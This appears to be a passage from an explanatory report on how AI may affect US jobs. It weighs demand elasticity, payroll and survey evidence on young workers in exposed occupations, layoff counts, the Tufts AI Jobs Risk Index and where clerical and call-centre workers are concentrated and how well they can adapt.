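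The only recent estimate of the price elasticity of demand for the whole legal market is weakly supported. Terms.Law's *The Question Every Lawyer Should Be Asking* puts it at around 0.4, based on empirical studies it does not name. At 0.4, doubling each lawyer's productivity would cut the number of lawyers by about a third. The estimate also averages very different kinds of work. Many people who need a will or have a dispute with a landlord go without a lawyer because of the cost and might buy help at a lower price, but demand for compulsory filings is capped.

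No comparable estimate seems to exist for bookkeeping, translation or customer support. Demand for bookkeeping probably responds little to price, because hardly anyone buys it for its own sake. If bookkeeping makes up 1 percent of a building firm's costs, halving its price makes a house only 0.5 percent cheaper, so the firm sells few extra houses and has few extra invoices to record. Some firms would want more bookkeeping for each house, such as weekly accounts instead of monthly ones, but most small firms seem unlikely to want twice as much. The same reasoning applies to data entry.

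Translation is different because much text goes untranslated because translating it costs too much. Lower prices could greatly increase demand, but that may not help translators if AI does the extra work alone. The number of customer support calls depends largely on how many customers a company has and how often something goes wrong. If support gets cheaper, companies might answer faster or offer more languages, or they might keep the savings.

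Broad employment data don't show which exposed occupations have capped demand. Gan found that white-collar occupations that mostly produce first drafts have grown more slowly than others in every period studied since 2012, with no break in the trend after 2022. That fits a long decline in clerical work that began before generative AI. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026), firms more exposed to AI agents had slower growth in job postings in all five broad occupation groups. In one version of the estimates, the drop was largest in sales and office jobs, at 1.62 percent for each standard deviation of exposure, while in another it was slightly larger in production and transport jobs. These groups combine bookkeepers with sales staff, who may face very different demand.

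The economist Alex Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect real-time economic data, according to *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026). Demand elasticities should be a priority, because Imas treats consumer demand as one of the two main factors that decide whether AI helps or harms workers in an occupation. Collecting them across the economy would mean recording prices and quantities for services that official statistics often track poorly, such as an hour of bookkeeping or a translated page. Elasticities can also only be measured after prices have moved, and by then some of the jobs may be gone.

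### Jobs with few tasks

The other factor for Imas is the number of tasks in a job, since a firm gains most from automating the last one. Imas and Soumitra Shukla make this case in a March 2026 essay in Imas's newsletter, *Ghosts of Electricity*, with trucking and warehousing as their main examples.

About 3 million Americans work as truck drivers. On long-haul routes, the job is mostly driving safely, while other people handle logistics and loading. A system that drives reliably would take over nearly the whole job. Imas and Shukla note that Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run driverless trucks commercially on limited routes. Many warehouse jobs are similarly narrow, such as picking, packing, sorting or moving pallets. Some firms abroad run "dark" warehouses around the clock with very few people.

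They contrast these workers with management consultants, who do research, analysis, presentations and client meetings. AI might draft the analysis and slides, leaving more time for clients. Consultants have much higher exposure scores than truck drivers, but a firm that automates one of their tasks still needs the consultant.

OpenAI's framework is poorly suited to detecting this risk because its exposure scores measure what language models can do, and driving a truck is not a language task. Richmond places any occupation with a low score in the group with less immediate change before considering demand or human necessity. The 46 percent figure should therefore not reassure people whose jobs are exposed to other kinds of AI.

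The argument applies better to long-haul driving than to local delivery, where drivers also unload, find addresses and deal with customers. Driverless trucks operate commercially on limited routes, but they are still some way from replacing drivers on every road, and regulators could slow their spread. Imas and Shukla do not estimate an elasticity of demand for trucking, though that elasticity would matter little to drivers if driverless trucks could do the whole job.

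Exposure scores also miss changes that come from outside a job's list of tasks. Evans gives the example of taxi drivers in *Predicting AI job exposure*. A "smartphone exposure" score in 2005 might have led people to expect better dispatching, but not Uber, which opened the trade to new drivers and wrecked the value of taxi licences that had cost up to $1 million. Some occupations that look safe on every measure in the table below could lose out in the same way.

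### Ten occupations compared

In this table, exposure means exposure to language models, and "GPT" marks an elasticity from Richmond's language-model estimates. The last column rates the evidence on how AI will affect employment in the occupation. Data entry keyers and bookkeeping clerks most clearly combine high exposure, probably capped demand and little need for a human to do the work. Customer service representatives come close, but it is less certain that demand for their work is capped.

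| Occupation | Exposure | Price elasticity of demand | Human necessity | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | Very high | Probably low; no published figure | Weak | Moderate: clear exposure, but only reasoning on demand |
| Bookkeeping clerks | High | Probably low; no published figure | Weak | Moderate: official projections and past losses to software agree |
| Customer service representatives | High | About 1 (GPT, Europe) | Weak, though many customers prefer a person | Moderate on time saved, weak on demand |
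| Translators | High | Unknown, possibly high | Strong for some legal work, weak elsewhere | Weak: time savings measured, demand not |
| Lawyers | High | Around 0.4, from unnamed studies | Strong: legal accountability | Weak on whether numbers will fall |
| School teachers | Moderate | 0.3 to 0.45 (GPT) | Strong: care and supervision | Moderate: the need for a person is clear, the elasticity is not |
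| Software developers | High | Among the highest (GPT) | Weak | Moderate: job postings are rising, for several possible reasons |
| Long-haul truck drivers | Low | Unknown | Physical, until trucks drive themselves | Weak: an argument and early commercial routes |
| Home health aides | Low | 0.8 (GPT) | Strong: physical care | Fairly strong for little change soon |
| Firefighters | Low | Among the lowest (GPT) | Strong: physical work | Strong for little change soon |

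## Are these jobs already being lost?

AI has not yet caused widespread job losses in the United States, but young people now find it harder to get hired in the occupations most exposed to it. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI, because hiring slowed around the time interest rates rose sharply and a pandemic hiring boom ended. There is little evidence on clerical and call-centre work.

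### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The paper tracks the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It groups occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI, mainly using 2023 scores from Eloundou and co-authors.

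Employment in the sample rose about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no general displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths while growing about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations now have 19 percent fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the others, up from 15 percent fewer in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

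Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite some contrary evidence from a study of California unemployment insurance claims, which found signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

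Employment also seems to depend on how people use AI in an occupation. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sorts conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment was about 10 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in how often users handed over tasks in an occupation. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people mostly work with the model. This pattern is consistent with AI already replacing beginners at some tasks while experienced people still have to direct it.

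The decline is also steeper where people use AI more. In the states that use Claude most relative to their workforce, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 19 percent. It fell about 21 percent in the West and 7 percent in the South. The West has much of the technology industry, which cut back after the pandemic for reasons other than AI, but the national pattern remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

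One finding directly relevant to clerical work is that, in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers as old as 30. Experience may protect these workers less than it protects graduates.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

The main objection is about timing. According to a research review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They argue that the timing fits rising interest rates better. The Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022, which makes borrowing more expensive and leads firms to put off hiring. Morgan Frank and co-authors also found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT.

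Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation and several others. They compared how young workers' employment changed in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed, then adjusted for other differences between those occupations.

| Adjusted for | Gap between most and least exposed, ages 22–25 (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
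| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for interest rates changes almost nothing, partly because the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI. But the adjustment may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work, because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

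A better reply is that the gap kept widening until at least June 2026. If higher interest rates had caused it, it should have stopped growing when rates stabilised and then fell. The gap also went beyond a correction of pandemic hiring. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young workers' employment in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. By November 2022 it had fallen about 13 points, which only reversed the earlier rise, and the remaining 17 points came after ChatGPT's release.

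Education is harder to dismiss, because adjusting for it halves the estimate. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically significant. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. Or AI may be hurting their job prospects because language models are best at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect being measured. The payroll data cannot show which explanation is right, so the gap that AI might explain is between about 8 and 18 points.

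Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the same work, that estimates comparing workers within the same firm became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data. They call their findings descriptive patterns and do not claim that AI caused them.

### Why national figures look calmer

ADP's sample has a larger share of big firms and AI-exposed occupations than the whole economy. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison using the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024, they found a gap of 2.2 points for young workers, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data over the same years. The survey estimate had a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the true gap could have been zero.

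The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ on education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weighted its 2024 survey. Both sources therefore show a decline among young office workers, but the 19 percent figure should not be applied to the whole country.

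Other researchers looked at the whole workforce and found little evidence of job losses from AI. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the share of workers in each occupation was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this began before AI tools became common. Measures of AI exposure and use showed no relation to changes in employment or unemployment. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, a Brookings article by the same researchers, explains that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the occupations at greatest risk should employ a shrinking share of workers, but that share did not shrink over 33 months.

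This result is compatible with the payroll study, because a shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations would barely show up in a measure of the whole workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. A 21-point shortfall among that 57 percent comes to at most about 1.2 percent of all workers, and some of those young people found other jobs.

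Two further studies found growth in exposed work. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Johnston and Makridis used US data up to 2024 and linked AI exposure to rising employment in whole sectors. The Lab also reports that Tucker found less hiring of young people in exposed industries, though some of that drop may predate ChatGPT. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, scored occupations by how people use Microsoft's Copilot. Occupations where AI was most applicable gained jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024. That period starts before generative AI and ends before companies could use AI agents that complete long tasks alone, so the results are a poor guide to late 2026.

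### What happens inside firms

Comparing occupations doesn't show whether the firms that adopt AI are the ones that stop hiring. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied individual firms using online résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023. They used a language model to identify employees who were building AI systems and what those systems were for, then measured how closely each system's purpose resembled the tasks of every occupation in the firm.

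Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and faster-growing, which could hide job losses. Hampole and colleagues addressed this problem by using hiring networks. If UnitedHealth often recruits from Target, and Target employs more and more AI developers, some of them will end up at UnitedHealth whether or not it had a particular need for AI. The researchers used these differences in AI hiring to estimate the effect of AI itself.

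They found two opposing effects. When AI's average overlap with an occupation's tasks rose by one standard deviation, the occupation's share of the firm's jobs fell by about 14 percent. When AI overlapped heavily with a few tasks and little with the rest, the share rose by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of this unevenness, because workers moved their effort to those other tasks. Their example of AI that reduces an occupation's share is a customer service chatbot, which affects nearly everything an agent does, while a system that files expense reports affects only a small part of most jobs.

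Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which created work in all occupations. Hampole and colleagues find that, with this growth included, the most exposed occupations gained a slightly larger share of total employment. This is less reassuring where demand is capped, because a firm that adopts AI may be growing by taking business from its rivals. The study also mostly measures AI from before chatbots became common, so it describes a much weaker technology than today's.

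Direct evidence of firms spending on AI in place of people comes from freelance work. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses and employs the author. It covers spending from mid-2021 to the third quarter of 2025 by firms that paid for freelancers through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT. The freelance sites' share of all spending fell from 0.66 percent to 0.14 percent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that used the sites in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

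Stevens then compared firms by how much they had relied on freelancers. The heaviest users cut the freelance share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users and raised their AI share by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the heaviest users spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. Stevens estimates 30 cents for the next group and thinks the true figure is between the two.

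AI probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Stevens sorted firms by what they spent on freelancers in one quarter of 2022, and firms often hire freelancers for a single project. A firm that spent unusually heavily in that quarter would probably have spent less three years later even without AI. Stevens acknowledges that the heaviest users' spending was already unusually high in late 2021. The cost comparison also leaves out AI from Google and Microsoft and the wages of staff who run the AI. The study shows that firms dropped freelancers and bought AI over the same period. Freelancers are also the easiest workers to drop, since firms can stop using them without a layoff.

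### Does capped demand explain who is losing work?

If the argument about demand is right, exposed occupations with capped demand should be losing jobs while equally exposed occupations with elastic demand hold steady or grow. The studies above do not separate these two groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention in a footnote that the effect of higher productivity depends on how elastic demand is, but they sort occupations by exposure and by how people use AI.

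The closest thing to a test is a table by Richmond, an OpenAI researcher, who used the government's monthly household survey to calculate unemployment in the study's four groups of occupations. The groupings depend partly on estimated demand.

| Group | Unemployment, early 2024 | Unemployment, early 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 3.3% | 3.6% | +0.3 |
| Likely to reorganise | 2.9% | 3.2% | +0.3 |
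| Could grow with AI | 3.5% | 3.8% | +0.3 |
| Less immediate change | 4.5% | 5.1% | +0.6 |

Over these two years, unemployment rose by the same amount in the jobs at higher risk and the jobs that could grow. AI could help with most of the work in both groups, but Richmond expects demand to save only the jobs that could grow. Unemployment rose most in the jobs that AI affects least, so something other than AI was probably driving it.

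The table is also a weak test of whether these jobs are being lost. Richmond assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so it does not count graduates who have never had a job in any group, and the payroll data show the damage among these graduates. A laid-off clerk who finds work in a restaurant counts as an employed restaurant worker. The figures start in early 2024, after office employment had begun to fall.

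The limited evidence on particular occupations doesn't show a clear link between job losses and demand either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found substantial declines in employment among young workers in both software development, where demand is probably elastic, and customer support, where it probably isn't. Stevens cites research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent after ChatGPT, although many customers might buy more translation at a lower price. These cases suggest that elastic demand has so far given beginners and freelancers little protection where AI can do the task alone. This is consistent with the earlier point that demand must be much more elastic to preserve jobs when AI replaces workers than when it makes them faster.

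A proper test would need several things:

- Estimates of elasticity that come from real prices and sales, preferably from before 2022, so that AI's own effects do not contaminate them.
- Pairs of occupations with similar exposure, pay, education and sensitivity to interest rates, but different elasticities.
- Evidence that AI has actually lowered the price.
- Counts of jobs and new hires by age, because unemployment rates miss people who never got in.
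- A separation of the tasks that AI does alone from those where it assists a person.

It might also be too early to see a difference. In the earlier example of bookkeeping clerks and software developers, a 10 percent speed-up left employment in the two occupations about 10 points apart. If AI has made people only 2 percent faster so far, the difference would be about 2 points, smaller than the margin of error in the Census comparison. So the lack of a visible difference is weak evidence against the theory, but there isn't much direct evidence for it yet either.

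### Missing jobs and announced layoffs in late 2026

The largest recent estimate covers office work as a whole. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers say the missing workers are people employers never hired.

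The figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap. A second finding points more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed.

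According to Axios' *Rough time for office workers* (2026), employment has shrunk since late 2022 in the information sector, in finance and insurance, and in professional and business services, even as their output has grown. Capped demand would produce this pattern if productivity grew faster than sales, but the same pattern would appear if firms were cutting the extra staff they hired in 2021.

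Layoffs attributed to AI are much rarer. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. Employers cited AI in 121,401 announced cuts in the first ten months of 2026, about 20 percent of the total. They cited only economic conditions more often, in 130,531 cuts. In October, employers blamed AI for 1,265 cuts. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 AI-related layoffs since May 2023, in fields including marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology.

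These counts rely on what employers choose to announce, and employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. Brookings points out that crediting AI for a layoff is more flattering to a chief executive than admitting to having hired too many people. Some layoffs also pay for AI that doesn't do the work of the people laid off. Broady and colleagues cite a Challenger report from spring 2026 suggesting that technology companies were moving money from salaries to AI spending, whether or not AI could replace the workers.

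Employers can also leave AI out of a layoff announcement. When the clothing retailer H&M said in February 2026 that it would lay off 181 people at a customer service call centre in Chicago, it did not mention AI. Companies have been closing call centres for decades to move the work abroad, so the closure alone does not show what caused it.

There is much less data on call-centre and clerical work than on office work overall. The evidence includes payroll data on young customer support workers and an October memo, reported by Wilkins, in which Goldman said that AI's effects had spread from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services. The government's household survey is too small to track young workers in a single occupation reliably. None of these sources shows whether bookkeeping jobs are falling faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects.

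Goldman's economists say a wave of AI layoffs has yet to arrive, but they still expect larger losses. They expect weak hiring and few layoffs to continue through 2027 before displacement grows. The bank forecasts that the cuts will probably wait for a recession, because companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Routine occupations lost many jobs in past recessions, especially after productivity booms, and did not get them back. Sceptics reply that managers keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If so, even capable AI may lead to fewer cuts than Goldman expects.

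Goldman also compares its layoff count with 319,000 new jobs building data centres (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). AI investment creates work, but few customer service agents can become electricians, and many construction jobs end when the building is finished.

### Why unfilled vacancies are harder to see

A company can substantially reduce its staff in an occupation without laying anyone off. Suppose it employs 100 clerks, 15 percent of whom leave each year, and it stops replacing them. It has 85 clerks after one year, 72 after two and 61 after three. The company has no layoffs to announce, most of the clerks who left did so by choice, and nobody files an unemployment claim because of the decision.

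The people who lose out are those who would have been hired, and there is no way to identify them individually. They apply for jobs, hear nothing, and take other work or stay in education. Counting them means estimating how many jobs would have existed without AI, which is why credible researchers' estimates range from roughly zero to 1.5 million lost jobs. Layoffs are easier to identify because each has a date, an employer, a number of workers and usually a place. US law generally requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs, so local newspapers and politicians hear about them in advance.

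Whether jobs are lost through layoffs or reduced hiring affects who can organise a political response. Laid-off workers know one another, may share a union, and can point to the company that dismissed them. A 23-year-old whose applications go unanswered can't tell whether the cause is AI, interest rates or a stronger candidate. Existing staff have less reason to protest while their own jobs look safe. Reduced hiring may therefore cause general anxiety about AI well before it leads to demands for particular laws.

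When telephone companies introduced the dial, the women already working as operators suffered most, while younger women found other jobs. AI, by contrast, seems so far to have spared most people who already have a job and made it harder for newcomers to get one. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that among displaced workers, those aged 35 and over are hurt most, with job searches lasting about five weeks longer.

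If firms use a recession to cut staff whom AI has already made unnecessary, several years of hidden change would appear as layoffs within a few months, among experienced workers with mortgages and families. Voters might then blame AI for too many of the job losses, or too few.

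## Where do the workers at risk live, and can they move to other work?

Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI and face capped demand live in almost every part of the United States. Customer service jobs cluster in places such as Salt Lake City, Phoenix and San Antonio, while bookkeeping jobs exist wherever there are businesses. A prominent map of AI job risk highlights San Jose, Washington and Boston instead, because it counts software developers and analysts among those most likely to lose work. Clerical workers will find it hard to move to other work wherever they live, because the jobs most like theirs face the same threat and the safer ones tend to pay less or need long training.

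### The Tufts index

Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University, published the American AI Jobs Risk Index in March 2026 with its report *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* The report projects that AI will displace 9.3 million of 151 million American jobs, or about 6 percent, within two to five years. The estimate ranges from 2.7 million to 19.5 million, depending on how fast firms adopt AI.

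The estimate for each occupation takes four steps.

1. The researchers measure how often people hand each kind of work to AI, using data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.
2. They assume that the most vulnerable tasks are already 25 percent automated and scale the others to match. Then they move every task the same distance along an S-shaped growth curve. A task that is 1 percent automated today ends up 60 percent automated, and one at 10 percent ends up at 94 percent.
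3. They work out how much of each occupation's work disappears and how much expertise the remaining work needs.
4. They turn both changes into job losses, using the relationship that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson found across occupations in recent decades. Finally, they reduce the losses for physical jobs.

The second step matters most, and it assumes both the 25 percent and the distance along the curve. Digital Planet gives no fixed way to convert that distance into years, so the two-to-five-year window does not follow from the curve.

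As a share of local jobs, projected losses are highest in San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco, Seattle, Austin, Boston and Raleigh. Some smaller university towns and state capitals also rank high, including Boulder, Ann Arbor, Madison and Olympia. New York is projected to lose the most jobs in total, more than 600,000, because it is so large. San Antonio, Riverside, St. Louis and Orlando are among the least affected of the 25 largest metropolitan areas.

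### Why technology cities top the ranking

Digital Planet says these cities rank high because they have many software developers, analysts, mathematicians and writers. Software developers, management analysts and market research analysts account for the largest losses of income. But the formula has no term for how customers respond to a lower price. If AI takes over the same share of the work in two desk jobs and changes the expertise they need by the same amount, the formula predicts the same job loss in both, even if a lower price would raise demand greatly for one and not at all for the other.

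The report's rule of thumb is that each additional percentage point of automation cuts jobs by 0.75 points. If a point of automation saves one percent of labour and prices fall to match, the basic formula would give that result at an elasticity of demand of about 0.25. The translation is rough, but it suggests that the index treats demand for the average occupation's output as close to capped. That may suit bookkeeping but not software, where demand is probably elastic.

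The researchers also left out jobs that AI creates because they thought the evidence was too limited. This biases the ranking as well as the total, since new AI jobs are likely to appear first in the same technology cities.

The Tufts map could still prove right about San Jose, because job prospects for young software developers have already worsened. But the map does not measure where capped demand will cost jobs. Digital Planet's finding that the states most at risk legislate about four times as much on AI as the safest ones depends on the map's ranking.

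### Where the capped-demand jobs are

Economists measure how concentrated an occupation is in one place with the location quotient:

location quotient = occupation's share of local jobs ÷ occupation's share of national jobs

A quotient of 1 means the occupation makes up the same share of jobs locally as nationally, and 2 means it makes up twice the share. The national shares come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey of employers for May 2025. It counts 2,595,750 customer service representatives, 1,373,680 bookkeeping clerks and 127,080 data entry keyers among 155.5 million jobs. The bookkeeping figure is lower than in the Bureau's projections partly because the survey excludes self-employed people.

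In the San Antonio area, for example, office and administrative support accounts for 144,930 jobs, or 12.9 percent of the total, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages in San Antonio-New Braunfels* (2026). That implies about 1.12 million jobs in all.

| Occupation | Jobs in San Antonio | Share of local jobs | Share of US jobs | Location quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
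| Customer service representatives | 34,730 | 3.09% | 1.67% | 1.85 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 8,960 | 0.80% | 0.88% | 0.90 |
| Data entry keyers | 1,090 | 0.10% | 0.08% | 1.18 |
| All three | 44,780 | 3.99% | 2.63% | 1.51 |

San Antonio has about 16,000 more customer service jobs than it would have at the national rate. If AI eliminated half of the jobs in all three occupations, the city would lose 2.0 percent of its jobs, compared with 1.3 percent for the country. That is much worse than the Tufts ranking suggests.

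A high quotient does not always mean many jobs. San Antonio's highest is 4.09, for correspondence clerks, and the city has 130 of them.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' metropolitan area ranking for May 2023 shows that the map of customer service work differs considerably from the Tufts map.

| Metropolitan area | Customer service jobs per 1,000 | Location quotient | Position in the Tufts index |
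|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose | 8.0 | 0.43 | Highest share of any major area |
| San Francisco | 9.5 | 0.51 | Among the highest |
| Seattle | 16.0 | 0.85 | Among the highest |
| Boston | 17.7 | 0.94 | Among the highest |
| San Antonio | 31.1 | 1.65 | Among the lowest of the large areas |
| Provo, Utah | 37.0 | 1.97 | High for a smaller city |

Salt Lake City had the highest quotient in the country, at 2.26, followed by Albany, Georgia, at 2.18. Phoenix had both a high quotient (1.79) and many jobs (77,280). Among the states, Utah, Arizona, Georgia, South Carolina and Florida had the highest concentrations, while California's quotient was 0.58. Arizona and Georgia have been closely contested in recent presidential elections, so a modest number of unhappy call-centre workers could matter more there than in California.

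Provo is high on both maps. A city with many software developers and many customer service workers could gain jobs in one occupation while losing them in the other.

Between May 2023 and May 2025, the Bureau's national count of customer service jobs fell by about 263,000, or 9 percent, while San Antonio's rose slightly. Companies may be closing scattered offices and keeping their large centres, but one city isn't enough evidence to show that. Each count combines three years of surveys, which makes the timing of the changes less clear. Companies may also have moved some of the work abroad or replaced it with older self-service software. The fall is consistent with displacement by AI but doesn't prove it.

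Bookkeeping jobs are spread more evenly because nearly every firm needs them. In May 2023, their location quotient was 0.93 in California, 0.98 in New York and 1.35 in Tennessee, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. WageDex's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks Salary*, which reprints the Bureau's May 2025 data, gives South Dakota the highest state quotient, at 2.52. A few large employers could produce that figure in such a small state. Data entry keyers hold fewer than one in a thousand jobs, so even if all those jobs disappeared, the loss would be hard to see in any city's employment figures.

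### Would the losses be local?

Factory job losses after 2000 fell mostly on certain places because manufacturing was concentrated there. Manufacturing provided about 17 million American jobs in 2000, roughly 13 percent of the total, but more than a third of the jobs in some Southern furniture and textile towns. If a town like that lost a quarter of its factory jobs, it would lose more than 8 percent of all its jobs, not counting those lost at shops and restaurants that depended on factory wages.

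Clerical work employs about as many people now as manufacturing did then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 17.8 million office and administrative support jobs, or 11.4 percent of all American jobs. But the share varies little from place to place. It is 12.0 percent in Provo, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), and 13.9 percent in Salt Lake City, according to another Bureau release. Salt Lake City's share is only about 1.2 times the national share, although the city had the country's highest concentration of customer service jobs in 2023. Construction and extraction workers, by contrast, make up 4.1 percent of American jobs and 14.8 percent of jobs in Midland, Texas, an oil city, or 3.6 times the national share.

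Customer service is also spread across industries. In May 2023, business support services, the industry that includes specialist call-centre companies, employed about 9 percent of customer service representatives. Many others worked for retailers, insurers, insurance agencies and banks. If demand for these workers fell, many employers would therefore each cut some staff, but a town would rarely lose its main workplace. The 181 people H&M laid off at its Chicago call centre were about 0.2 percent of the metropolitan area's customer service workers.

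Losses of capped-demand jobs would therefore probably be spread out, with moderate clusters in the Mountain West, Texas and parts of the South. Small cities that depend on a few call centres could be exceptions. Albany, Georgia, may be one, with 2,450 customer service jobs in a labour market of about 60,000. If AI also displaced software developers and analysts, San Jose and Seattle could suffer a local shock closer to that of a factory town, though the workers affected would be much better paid.

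### Who is least able to adapt

A laid-off software developer with savings in Seattle is in a very different position from a 58-year-old office clerk in a small town. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a Brookings study, try to measure the difference. They score 356 occupations, covering about 96 percent of the workforce, on four things:

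- **Savings.** People with money in the bank can spend longer looking for a suitable job.
- **Age.** After the Great Recession, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44.
- **Local density.** Changing jobs costs less in places with many employers.
- **Transferable skills.** The score gives more weight to skills that growing occupations use.

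Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, 26.5 million have above-average scores for capacity to adapt, including software developers, lawyers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million work in occupations that are also in the quarter least able to adapt. About 86 percent of them are women.

Most of the 6.1 million do clerical work. The largest occupations are office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million), receptionists (965,000) and medical secretaries (831,000). These four total about 6 million, so the group seems to exclude the country's customer service representatives and bookkeeping clerks. Those workers may have more savings or more transferable skills than secretaries, or they may fall just below the exposure cutoff. The workers least able to adapt are therefore a different group from those with the clearest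 case for capped demand, although many secretaries probably face capped demand too, since a firm seldom wants twice as much secretarial work when it gets cheaper.

The size of the group is also uncertain. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), the working paper behind the Brookings study, gives the same 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce studied. The version published as a book chapter gives 3.3 million, or 2.5 percent.

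These workers hold between 2.4 and 6.9 percent of jobs, depending on the metropolitan area. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky. Universities and state governments employ many clerks, and they answer to legislators and voters, who may protect clerical jobs longer than a private company would or cut them quickly when budgets are tight. San Jose and Seattle, near the top of the Tufts ranking, have the largest concentrations of exposed workers who can adapt well.

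Scores for whole occupations hide large differences between workers. Many bookkeeping clerks, for example, are close to retirement. Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* reports that about 86.5 percent were women in 2024 and that 39.4 percent are between 50 and 64. More than a quarter are between 55 and 64. If firms didn't replace those who retire, employment could fall by a quarter in ten years without a layoff, compared with the 6 percent decline the Bureau projects.

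Turnover can cushion job losses across office work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 1.7 million openings a year in office and administrative support over the decade to 2035, even as total employment in the group declines, because so many people leave these occupations permanently. This turnover protects workers only if AI reduces demand slowly. A firm that can do without half its clerks within two years will not wait for them to retire, and a 58-year-old who loses a job then will have trouble finding another.

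### Why the nearest jobs offer little escape

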